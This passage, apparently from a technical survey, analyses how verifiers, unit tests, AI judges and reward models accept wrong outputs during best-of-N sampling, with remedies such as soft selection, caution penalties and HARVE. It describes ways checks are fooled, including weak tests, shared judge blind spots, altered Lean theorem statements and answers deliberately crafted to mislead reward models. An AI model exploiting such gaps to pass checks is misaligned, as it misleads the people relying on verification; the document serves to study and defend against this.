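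## Do tests, repeated judging or several scorers remove the problem?

A check that only accepts or rejects a path gives no extreme scores, so it avoids the problem of unreliable scores at the top of the range. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, work this way, and so does an AI judge that answers yes or no. The system draws several paths, discards those that fail, and returns one of the rest. On any one question, drawing more paths can no longer make the result worse, but wrong paths that pass the check limit how high the success rate can rise.

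### The precision ceiling

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's paths are correct, and the check accepts a correct path with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A random path is correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and is accepted with probability $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$. The share of accepted paths that are correct, called the precision, is therefore $\tau p/s$.

If the system picks at random among the accepted paths, it succeeds when at least one path has passed and the pick is correct. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent paths passes is $1-(1-s)^N$. The chance that the pick is correct equals the precision, however many paths have passed. Iyengar's formula is the product of the two:

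$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Suppose 30% of paths are correct, and the check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $\tau p=0.27$ and $s=0.27+0.07=0.34$, so the ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

| Paths drawn | Coverage | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 76.6% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79.3% |
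| 64 | over 99.9% | 79.4% |

With a single path, the check slightly lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct path and there is no other to return. In Iyengar's data on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from an AI verifier cut the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct among accepted}}{\text{wrong among accepted}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f}$$

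Reducing false acceptances helps far more than accepting the last few correct paths. In the example, lowering $f$ from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling to 97%, while raising $\tau$ from 90% to 100% only raises it to 81%. The ceiling also falls on harder questions. If only 5% of paths are correct, the original check's ceiling is 32%.

A majority vote among the accepted paths can exceed this ceiling. In the example, 79% of accepted paths reach the correct answer, so it almost always wins when there are many such paths. On the harder question only 32% do, so a wrong answer with a larger share would win. The ceiling matters most for programs and written proofs, where a vote isn't possible.

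### What weak unit tests let through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued for such a ceiling using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They collected at least 50 programs per task from each of several models and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and treated those results as correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

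Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct (precision) was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so no amount of sampling could reach that accuracy. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered a system that keeps writing programs until one passes the tests, and counted a wrong program as worse than none. In their model of Llama-3.1-8B's results on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes is therefore correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Later passes are less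 likely to be correct because easy tasks rarely need a third attempt, so a task that gets that far is almost certainly hard.

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should therefore stop after two attempts. In the experiments, with a penalty four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Without a penalty, further attempts don't reduce the number of tasks solved, so the downward curves that Stroebl and colleagues report depend on it.

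Iyengar describes a replication of this work but measured a different quantity, the probability that a wrong program passes ($f$ in the formula). On HumanEval+, this probability rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, and the three models tested on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, were in the same order on both measures.

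A stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. For a weak model that writes a correct program 10% of the time and whose wrong programs pass 1.5% of the time, about 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs probably pass more often because they are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite omits.

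With scored verifiers, changing the pass mark can remove this effect. For 16 of 19 reward models on MATH-500, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed mark more often than wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar set a separate mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19 reward models. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger model has to measure again how often the tests accept wrong answers.

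### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Research on mathematics problems usually checks solutions against an answer key, so any path that ends in the right answer passes. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had human annotators read the steps. They tested Llama models and Qwen models specialized in mathematics on three sets of problems, drawing up to 256 solutions per problem. For weighted voting, the annotators read the highest-scored solution that reached the winning answer.

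The annotators looked for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. One problem asked for the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. The model built a much shorter tower, but the last digit is 6 either way. In another case, the model listed the stages of a solution without doing any of the calculations, then stated the correct answer.

Drawing more solutions raised accuracy, whether judged by the answer key or by people, but the two measures still differed at every pool size. Faulty reasoning was more common on harder problems and in the general models. On AIME problems, the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate of faulty reasoning than the 70B Llama model, which tended to skip steps. AI judges, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding these errors.

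Such flaws matter if the user needs the reasoning itself or the developer trains on the solutions, though they don't hurt a vote on final answers. They also affect how much room for improvement researchers see. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that faulty reasoning was much more common among the successes counted in coverage than among the solutions chosen by best-of-N. So part of the apparent gap between coverage and best-of-N consists of lucky answers, which a scorer that checks the reasoning would be right to reject.

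### When more judges make precision worse

Asking an AI judge several times, or asking several judges, and following the majority seems an obvious way to reduce false acceptances. Let $T_k$ be the probability that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts a correct path, and $F_k$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The precision ceiling becomes

$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k+(1-p)F_k}$$

For a given question, $p$ is fixed, so the ceiling depends only on the ratio $F_k/T_k$. Using $k$ verdicts instead of one lowers it exactly when

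$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Majority judging lowers the ceiling only if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In Iyengar's example, a judge accepts each path in one group, made up of 60% of the wrong paths, on 75% of calls. It accepts each of the other 40% on only 5% of calls. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong paths. With very many calls, the majority accepts every path in the first group and none in the second, so false acceptances rise to 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct paths and never accepts the rest, more calls don't change its true acceptances. If 40% of all paths are correct, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%.

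Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. If the judge instead accepts every correct path on 60% of calls, a majority vote over many calls accepts them all. True acceptances then rise from 60% to 100%, while false acceptances rise from 47% to 60%. Because true acceptances grow by a larger factor, the ceiling on precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight AI judges, sending each call to one of the eight at random. The paths came from Llama-3.1-70B. The table compares one call with a majority vote of nine calls.

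| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong paths accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct paths accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling, one call | 71.7% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 71.8% | 63.8% |
| Change in success, 4 to 64 paths | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the condition held for all the paths pooled together, and for 61% of the questions when each was taken separately. The harm was still tiny, because false and true acceptances grew by nearly the same factor, and nine calls mostly wasted computation. On GPQA, the condition did not hold overall, and nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions.

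Even where extra judging helps, it uses computation that could produce more paths. Iyengar counted a judge call as the same amount of computation as a path and fixed the total budget. On GPQA, always making nine calls per path scored an average of 3.8 points lower than the best division of the budget between paths and calls, and always making one call scored 2.6 points lower. On MATH-500, the losses were 1.7 and 0.1 points.

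The MATH-500 judges failed to correct one another because they accepted many of the same errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Individual judges accepted about half of them, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

### What independent errors would buy

A stricter rule accepts a path only if every check does. The table shows the precision ceiling under this rule for the earlier example, where 30% of paths are correct and each check accepts 90% of correct paths and 10% of wrong ones. In the last column, 5% of wrong paths are certain to pass every check, and the rest pass each check independently at a rate that keeps the check's overall acceptance of wrong paths at 10%. In both columns, the checks reject correct paths independently.

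| Checks | All errors independent | 5% of wrong paths fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 97% | 87% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Two independent checks remove most of the problem. If the checks share a blind spot, almost all the wrong paths that pass two checks will pass any number of them, so further checks mainly reject correct paths and precision falls. If the checks also rejected the same correct paths, precision would level off at about 89%.

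*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives an example of such a chain of checks in which a 10% blind spot limits reliability to 91%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers whose blind spots were independent by design, and rejected an answer if any of them rejected it. This lowered the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40. Neither result shows how independent real verifiers are.

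Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

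independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though using the test data to choose the best judge somewhat inflates its score. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

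These figures may overstate how much judges share errors on mathematics. The label counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some shared "errors" could therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. However, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

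*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Using judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independence.

### Combining many weak scorers

An ensemble can also combine reward models with AI judges and give better scorers more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, the ensemble whose scores Iyengar used for best-of-N. Weaver uses up to 33 open models as scorers, turns each score into an accept or reject vote, and discards the least useful scorers. It then estimates how accurate the others are and combines their votes into a probability that the path is correct.

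Weaver needs few questions with known answers because it estimates accuracy mostly from how often scorers agree. For two scorers' votes $S_i$ and $S_j$, and with $Y=1$ for a correct path and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, it assumes that

$$P(S_i,S_j)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}P(S_i\mid Y=y)\,P(S_j\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)$$

The left side can be counted without knowing which paths are correct. Once a small labeled set gives the overall share of correct paths, repeating this for every pair of scorers gives enough equations to estimate each scorer's accuracy.

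The equation holds only if the scorers' errors are independent among correct paths and among wrong ones, so that any extra agreement comes from correctness. If two scorers both overrate long or repetitive paths, the method can treat their shared bias as accuracy and give both of them more weight. This is a realistic worry because restating earlier steps inflated scores from several PRMs in tests by Shihab and colleagues.

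Even so, Weaver did very well in the main experiments. For each question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 responses from Llama-3.3-70B and returned the one with the highest combined score. This is best-of-N with an ensemble as the scorer. MMLU College, like MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice test.

| Benchmark | Single response | Majority vote | Ten reward models, averaged | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
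| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 41.3% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 88.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 71.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than the majority vote on three of the four benchmarks, so adding scorers isn't enough by itself. Weaver's advantage also grew more slowly as it used more scorers, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

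Weaver's 72.1% on GPQA-Diamond is hard to reconcile with the roughly 43% that Iyengar got from the released Weaver scores, although Iyengar's test differed in using 646 GPQA questions, another version of Llama and at most 64 paths. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, which they sorted by the observed share of correct responses. That sorting requires an answer key, so any result that depends on it would overstate what a user could achieve on new questions. The 72.1% result therefore needs to be replicated on questions whose answers were not used to set the weights.

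*FUSE* (2026), a later method, combines verifiers without any labeled answers. It criticizes simple combination rules for ignoring differences in the verifiers' ability and the statistical dependence between them. Allowing for dependence can stop a system from counting the same evidence several times, but it can't reveal an error that every verifier misses.

### Formal proofs and what they state

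Formal proof checkers come closest to removing false acceptances. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If a person has written the theorem correctly in Lean and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true. The precision ceiling is then essentially 100%, and drawing more paths can only help. Kernels can have bugs, and one in Lean affected soundness, the guarantee that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. Checking proofs with several separately written kernels reduces this risk.

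The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Karazoupis demonstrated this problem in December 2026, in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The natural formal statement is that for every such number $n$ there are primes $p$ and $q$ with $p+q=n$. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a condition that amounts to $p+q-n=0$.

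The two differ in Lean, though they look equivalent, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $6-20$ equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered condition for every even number from 6 up, which makes this version of the conjecture trivial to prove. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which used ordinary arithmetic and no added assumptions. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 add up to the target only when the target is 6.

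The six kernels worked correctly, but they all received the same altered statement, so using six gave no protection against the alteration. Karazoupis built the example on purpose, so it shows that such a mismatch can pass but not how often one occurs by accident.

A related dispute concerns the written proof, not the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem establishes that theorem even if the written argument differs, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

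A wrong statement is most likely when the same model writes both the theorem and its proof, because accidentally making the theorem easier also makes the proof more likely to pass. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts state the intended theorem and prove it, while 3% prove an easier theorem by mistake. The kernel accepts both, so only 40% of the accepted attempts prove what the user wanted, no matter how many attempts the system draws. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) accordingly recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. If a person settles and checks the statement before the model begins, the 3% no longer pass.

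## Which selection rules and scorer repairs reduce the damage?

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy for false positives. One changes the selection rule so that extreme scores count for less, and the other corrects the scorer. Nearly all the tests use natural errors, meaning mistakes a scorer makes on paths nobody wrote to fool it. Of the remedies described here, only HARVE, a correction for reward models, has results on deliberately misleading answers.

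### Selecting less hard

Soft best-of-N picks a path at random but gives higher-scored paths better odds. It draws $N$ paths and returns path $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

Soft best-of-N gives every path the same chance of being selected at $\lambda=0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-N as $\lambda$ grows. Suppose, as before, that 60% of paths are correct and score 0.8, 39.5% are wrong and score 0.3, and 0.5% are wrong but score 1.0. In a very large pool, soft best-of-N succeeds 95% of the time at $\lambda=7.6$, 69% at $\lambda=20$ and 0.5% at $\lambda=50$. Ordinary best-of-N would almost always fail in a pool that large, but with only six paths it succeeds 97% of the time. A small pool therefore works slightly better here than a soft rule and uses far less compute.

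Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, $\mu$, instead of the two in soft best-of-N, $N$ and $\lambda$. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average $\mu$, adds 1, generates that many paths and returns the highest-scoring one. For scores converted to percentiles, they show that this comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high average score and staying near the model's usual output. But this result is about the score, which may be unreliable. In the example above, best-of-Poisson's success rate peaks at 95.5%, with an average of 7.5 paths.

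Both rules need a good setting, which HedgeTune is designed to find. It takes a set of paths with known true quality, converts their scores to percentiles $u$, and estimates the average quality $q(u)$ at each percentile. For best-of-N it then solves

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes as $N$ grows, so a solution marks a turning point. HedgeTune does the same for $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

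For reasoning questions, knowing the true quality requires an answer key. The labeled set also has to be large enough to include the rare overrated paths. In the example, 100 labeled paths would probably include none, so HedgeTune would find no turning point and the largest pool would look best. The curve can also turn twice, in which case the equation has another solution at the low point.

In their first test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scorer perfect except at the top, where true quality fell as the score rose. When this fault affected the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once pools reached about 50 responses. In their second test, with small trained reward models, tuned soft best-of-N matched the peak of the best-of-N curve and avoided the later decline. Neither test included responses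 written to raise the score. A setting tuned on ordinary paths would become unreliable if the model later trained on the scorer.

### Distrusting unusual paths

The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's usual output. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a rule makes some paths much more common than they were. Maximizing the average score minus this penalty multiplies the original probability of a path with score $s$ by

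$$\max\left(0,\frac{s-c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $c$ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm approximates this by accepting or rejecting sampled paths at random, with better odds for higher scores.

The multiplier grows linearly with the score, while soft best-of-N's grows exponentially, so an overrated path gains less from its last few tenths of a point. In the same example, the ideal version of this rule succeeds 98.8% of the time at $\beta=0.3$, 97.5% at $\beta=0.06$ and 89% at $\beta=0.01$. It fails completely only when $\beta$ is about 0.001.

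Huang and colleagues also prove that no rule can do much better in the worst case. Let $\varepsilon^2$ again be the scorer's average squared error, and let $C$ be 1 divided by the probability that the model writes the best response. Every rule loses at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ in some case. If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the model writes the best response 4% of the time, this loss is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the pessimistic rule comes within a constant factor of this limit, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows. On GSM8K, its accuracy held steady in large pools, while best-of-N's fell.

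The pessimistic rule's steady performance is only a modest achievement if a smaller pool would have done as well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize the rule, which Block also worked on, as too conservative because it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. They attribute this to the rule penalizing every departure from the usual output in the same way, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about that path.

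Their alternative, which they call caution, estimates how unfamiliar each path is. A reward model converts a path into a list of numbers before it computes a score. Caution trains a small second network to predict these numbers on ordinary responses. A large prediction error suggests that the path is unlike those responses, so the method lowers its score:

$$s_{\text{cautious}}=s-\lambda\,\lVert P-T\rVert^2$$

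Here $T$ is the reward model's list of numbers, and $P$ is the prediction. Training the predictor requires questions and the model's own responses, but no correct answers.

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST reward model, with pools of up to 512 paths. The predictor trained only on GSM8K responses. Each table cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 paths.

| Score used | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
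|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%; 71.5% | 11.5%; 8.5% | 17.3%; 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%; 80.3% | 13.6%; 11.9% | 22.9%; 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%; 81.1% | 12.3%; 10.1% | 18.5%; 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% over the reward model's peak and 15.5% over its final accuracy. They also say that accuracy rose throughout, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from the peak.

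On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, but the accuracies are suspiciously low. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 48% on MATH problems for the same Llama model. The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is also far below what guessing would achieve, since many of the questions are multiple-choice. The grader probably marked many responses wrong because they had no answer in the required format.

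Part of caution's success could come from demoting responses that don't follow the required format. In one GSM8K example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was wrong and didn't follow the required format, and caution moved it down to 996th. A system that already discards paths without a readable answer might gain less.

Caution can't detect mistakes that the model makes often, because they look familiar. It may also reject unusual but correct methods. Meaningless text that earns a high score should look unfamiliar, so caution might catch it, but Yu and colleagues tested only the model's own responses.

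### Letting high-scoring paths vote

Best-of-N can return a different answer when it draws a new pool. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 500 mathematics problems and found that best-of-64 succeeded with a probability between 10% and 90% on about 175 of them. If the correct answer is the most likely result, running best-of-N many times and taking a majority vote would almost always find it, but would take many times as much compute.

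Majority-of-the-Bests gets a similar effect from one pool by bootstrapping. It draws thousands of random subsets of $m$ paths, allowing repeats, picks the top-scored path in each, and returns the answer that those paths give most often. It needs no labeled data, and $m$ can simply be about $\sqrt N$.

Only the order of the scores matters, so this is really a weighted vote based on rank. If the best path has rank $r=1$, the path with rank $r$ wins a subset with probability

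$$w_r=\left(\frac{N-r+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-r}{N}\right)^m$$

This is close to Kang and colleagues' rank weight $(N-r+1)^p$ with $p=m-1$. With 128 paths and $m=11$, the top path has 8% of the vote and the top ten have 59%. At $m=N$ the top path would have 63%, so the rule would become best-of-N.

In the example with one overrated path in 200, the success rate of best-of-N drops below 50% at 139 paths. With Majority-of-the-Bests and $m=\sqrt N$, it stays above 50% until the pool has about 19,000 paths, even if all the overrated paths give the same answer.

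Rakhsha and colleagues tested 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generators and two ORMs, and the method beat best-of-N in 25 of them. The table shows percent accuracy with 128 paths generated by Qwen2.5-3B and scored by GRM, one of the two ORMs.

| Rule | MATH-500 | Chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 63.95 | 49.00 | 80.95 | 77.70 |
| Majority vote | 66.40 | 52.50 | 80.40 | 76.20 |
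| Weighted vote | 67.45 | 53.10 | 81.25 | 54.90 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 69.95 | 56.45 | 82.85 | 77.40 |

The weighted vote's collapse on CommonsenseQA may come from negative scores. If a reward model gives paths scores below zero, each extra path lowers its answer's total, so popular answers lose. Using ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem. On MATH-500, Majority-of-the-Bests matched the weighted vote for one of the six pairs of generator and ORM and beat it by up to 2.5 points for the other five.

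When a wrong answer is the one most likely to score highest in a subset, Majority-of-the-Bests returns it almost every time, whereas best-of-N would sometimes return the correct answer by chance.

Best-of-Majority, from Di and colleagues, discards every answer whose share of the paths is below a threshold $\alpha$, then returns the highest-scored answer that remains. The threshold limits the scorer's error on the remaining answers. If the scorer is wrong by $e$ about an answer with share $\alpha$, that answer alone contributes $\alpha e^2$ to the average squared error, so $e$ can't exceed $\varepsilon/\sqrt\alpha$ when that average is $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit is 0.22 for an answer with 5% of the paths and 0.5 for one with 1%.

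Di and colleagues prove that the rule is "minimax-optimal", meaning that no other rule has a much better worst case. Their result covers systems that submit one answer or several. The proof assumes that exactly one answer is best, and it includes a separate term for the scorer's error on that answer. It also sets $\alpha$ to three quarters of the share of paths that reach the best answer, but nobody knows that share for a new question. If $\alpha$ is too high, the rule discards the correct answer.

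In tests with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 paths, while Best-of-Majority did not fall significantly. With 500 paths on MATH-500, accuracy was 83.6% for best-of-N, 86.4% for the majority vote, and between 86.0% and 87.4% for Best-of-Majority, depending on $\alpha$. With the best $\alpha$, Best-of-Majority got five more questions right than the majority vote, but picking $\alpha$ after seeing the results overstates the gain a user should expect.

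*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) proposes two hybrid votes. The hybrid majority reward vote returns the most common answer if at least half the paths agree on it. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the path that a PRM scores highest. The weighted reward-frequency vote takes each answer's average PRM score and its share of the paths, rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages the two.

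If a question has only two candidate answers, and one is more common while the other scores higher, both end up with 0.5 after rescaling. The vote is then a tie, no matter how large the gap in counts or scores is.

Han and colleagues tested both hybrid votes with three PRMs on MATH and GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K. With up to 128 paths from a Qwen mathematics model, both beat the majority vote and best-of-N. But the choice of rule could not affect the result on most of the 500 MATH problems, because all 128 paths were correct on more than half of them and none was correct on about 100. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrids may also fail to help when the majority vote is poor.

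None of these four rules works when the scorer overrates a popular wrong answer. In the earlier example, 45% of paths are correct and score 0.55, 30% share a wrong answer and score 0.9, and the rest are scattered across other answers and score 0.05. A majority vote returns the correct answer, but Majority-of-the-Bests, Best-of-Majority and both hybrids return the wrong answer that scores 0.9.

### Using the verifier while the path is being written

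All the rules so far choose among finished paths, so they can't help if no path is correct. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, uses a verifier to guide each step. The generator proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

$$w=(V\hat Q)^\alpha$$

Here $V$ is a PRM's estimate of how likely the step is to be correct, and $\hat Q$ is a second model's estimate of how likely the path is to end in the right answer. A larger $\alpha$ gives the verifier more influence. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five proposals at random, favoring those with a high $w$. It writes five paths this way and takes a plain majority vote.

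Training the second model requires problems with known answers. Fadeeva and colleagues used soft rollout labels, with ten completions of each partial solution.

The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks. Compute is in trillions of operations per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | 47.9% | 2 |
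| Majority vote, 25 paths | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 paths | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search, using $V$ | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search, using $\hat Q$ | 58.7% | 211 |
| Beam search using $\hat Q$, then majority vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Guided paths, $\alpha=1$ | 59.5% | 195 |
| Guided paths, $\alpha=10$ | 63.1% | 290 |

At $\alpha=10$, the method beat the weighted vote by 3.7 points. The gain was 0.6 points on MATH and 8.3 points on a set of 100 logic puzzles. Part of the method's advantage over beam search came from using both estimates. When beam search also used both and ended with a majority vote, it scored 60.8%, 2.3 points below the method. Most of the compute goes to the verifier, so a majority vote could use about 160 paths with the same compute as 25 guided paths.

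Random selection may make guided sampling less prone than beam search to over-optimizing for high scores. On two benchmarks outside the PRM's training area, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while guided sampling was more stable. Guided sampling also held up comparatively well when Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks.

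A consistent bias would be a harder test than random noise. In the ideal version of the method at $\alpha=1$, an answer's share of the guided paths is proportional to its original share times its average score. A weighted vote uses the same product, so the wrong answer in the 45% and 30% example would still win. At $\alpha=10$, it would become about 90 times as common as the correct answer. The limit of five proposals reduces this effect, because choosing among five can make any particular kind of step at most five times as likely as before.

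### Averaging out a scorer's preferences

If a PRM rewards certain phrases or layouts, correcting it might help every selection rule at once. In an example of this problem from Song and colleagues, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

Causal Reward Adjustment first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the PRM's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then mark the reasoning steps that are wrong but score highly. A statistical test picks out the features whose activity differs most between these steps and all others.

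To score a new step, the method sets the suspect features to each of several values $z$, reruns the rest of the PRM, and averages the resulting scores:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=\sum_z P(z)\,s(\text{step},z)$$

$P(z)$ is how often each value of $z$ occurs in the data. The adjusted score therefore no longer depends on how active the suspect features were in that step.

Song and colleagues tested two PRMs with three generators, using beam search. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, with a gain in all 12 comparisons. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on scores, so the selected features do affect the PRM's scores.

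The causal argument requires these features to be irrelevant to correctness, but the test doesn't prove that they are. The labels compare high-scoring wrong steps with everything else, so a selected feature could also carry useful information about errors, and averaging over it would discard that information. The correction also lowered the scores of the marked steps by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave a step scored 0.973 at about 0.93. The paper calls these high-scoring mistakes "reward hacking", but they are natural errors found during ordinary search.

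### Answers written to mislead

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on answers that an AI had deliberately made flawed. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of one good and one misleading answer. Two attorneys prepared the good answers for 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one, keeping its length and structure but introducing a single fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. Law students reviewed the pairs. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark.

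Eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs. They made errors much more often on some faults. When the misleading answer left out necessary caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE corrects the last stage of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the answer. Writing $h$ for those numbers and $w$ for the weights, the score is $w\cdot h$. For each type of fault that a model handles badly, HARVE takes the training pairs that fooled it and averages the change in $h$ from the good answer to the misleading one. It then reduces the weights along these directions:

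$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

where $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the directions. This requires labeled pairs but no retraining. At $\alpha=1$, moving in one of these directions no longer changes the score. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so the corrected models penalize what they used to reward. This could hurt an honest answer that leaves out caveats because none is needed.

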